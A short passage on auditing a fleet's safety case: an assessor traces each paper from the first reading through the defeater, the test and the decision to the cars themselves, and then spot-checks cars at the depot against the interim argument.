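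For each paper, the assessor follows the trail from the first reading through the defeater, the test and the decision to the cars themselves. Haddon-Cave repeats a complaint from an earlier rail inquiry that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice. For this fleet, the last step is to visit the depot, pick a few cars at random, and check that their camera model, software version and speed limit match those specified in the interim argument.
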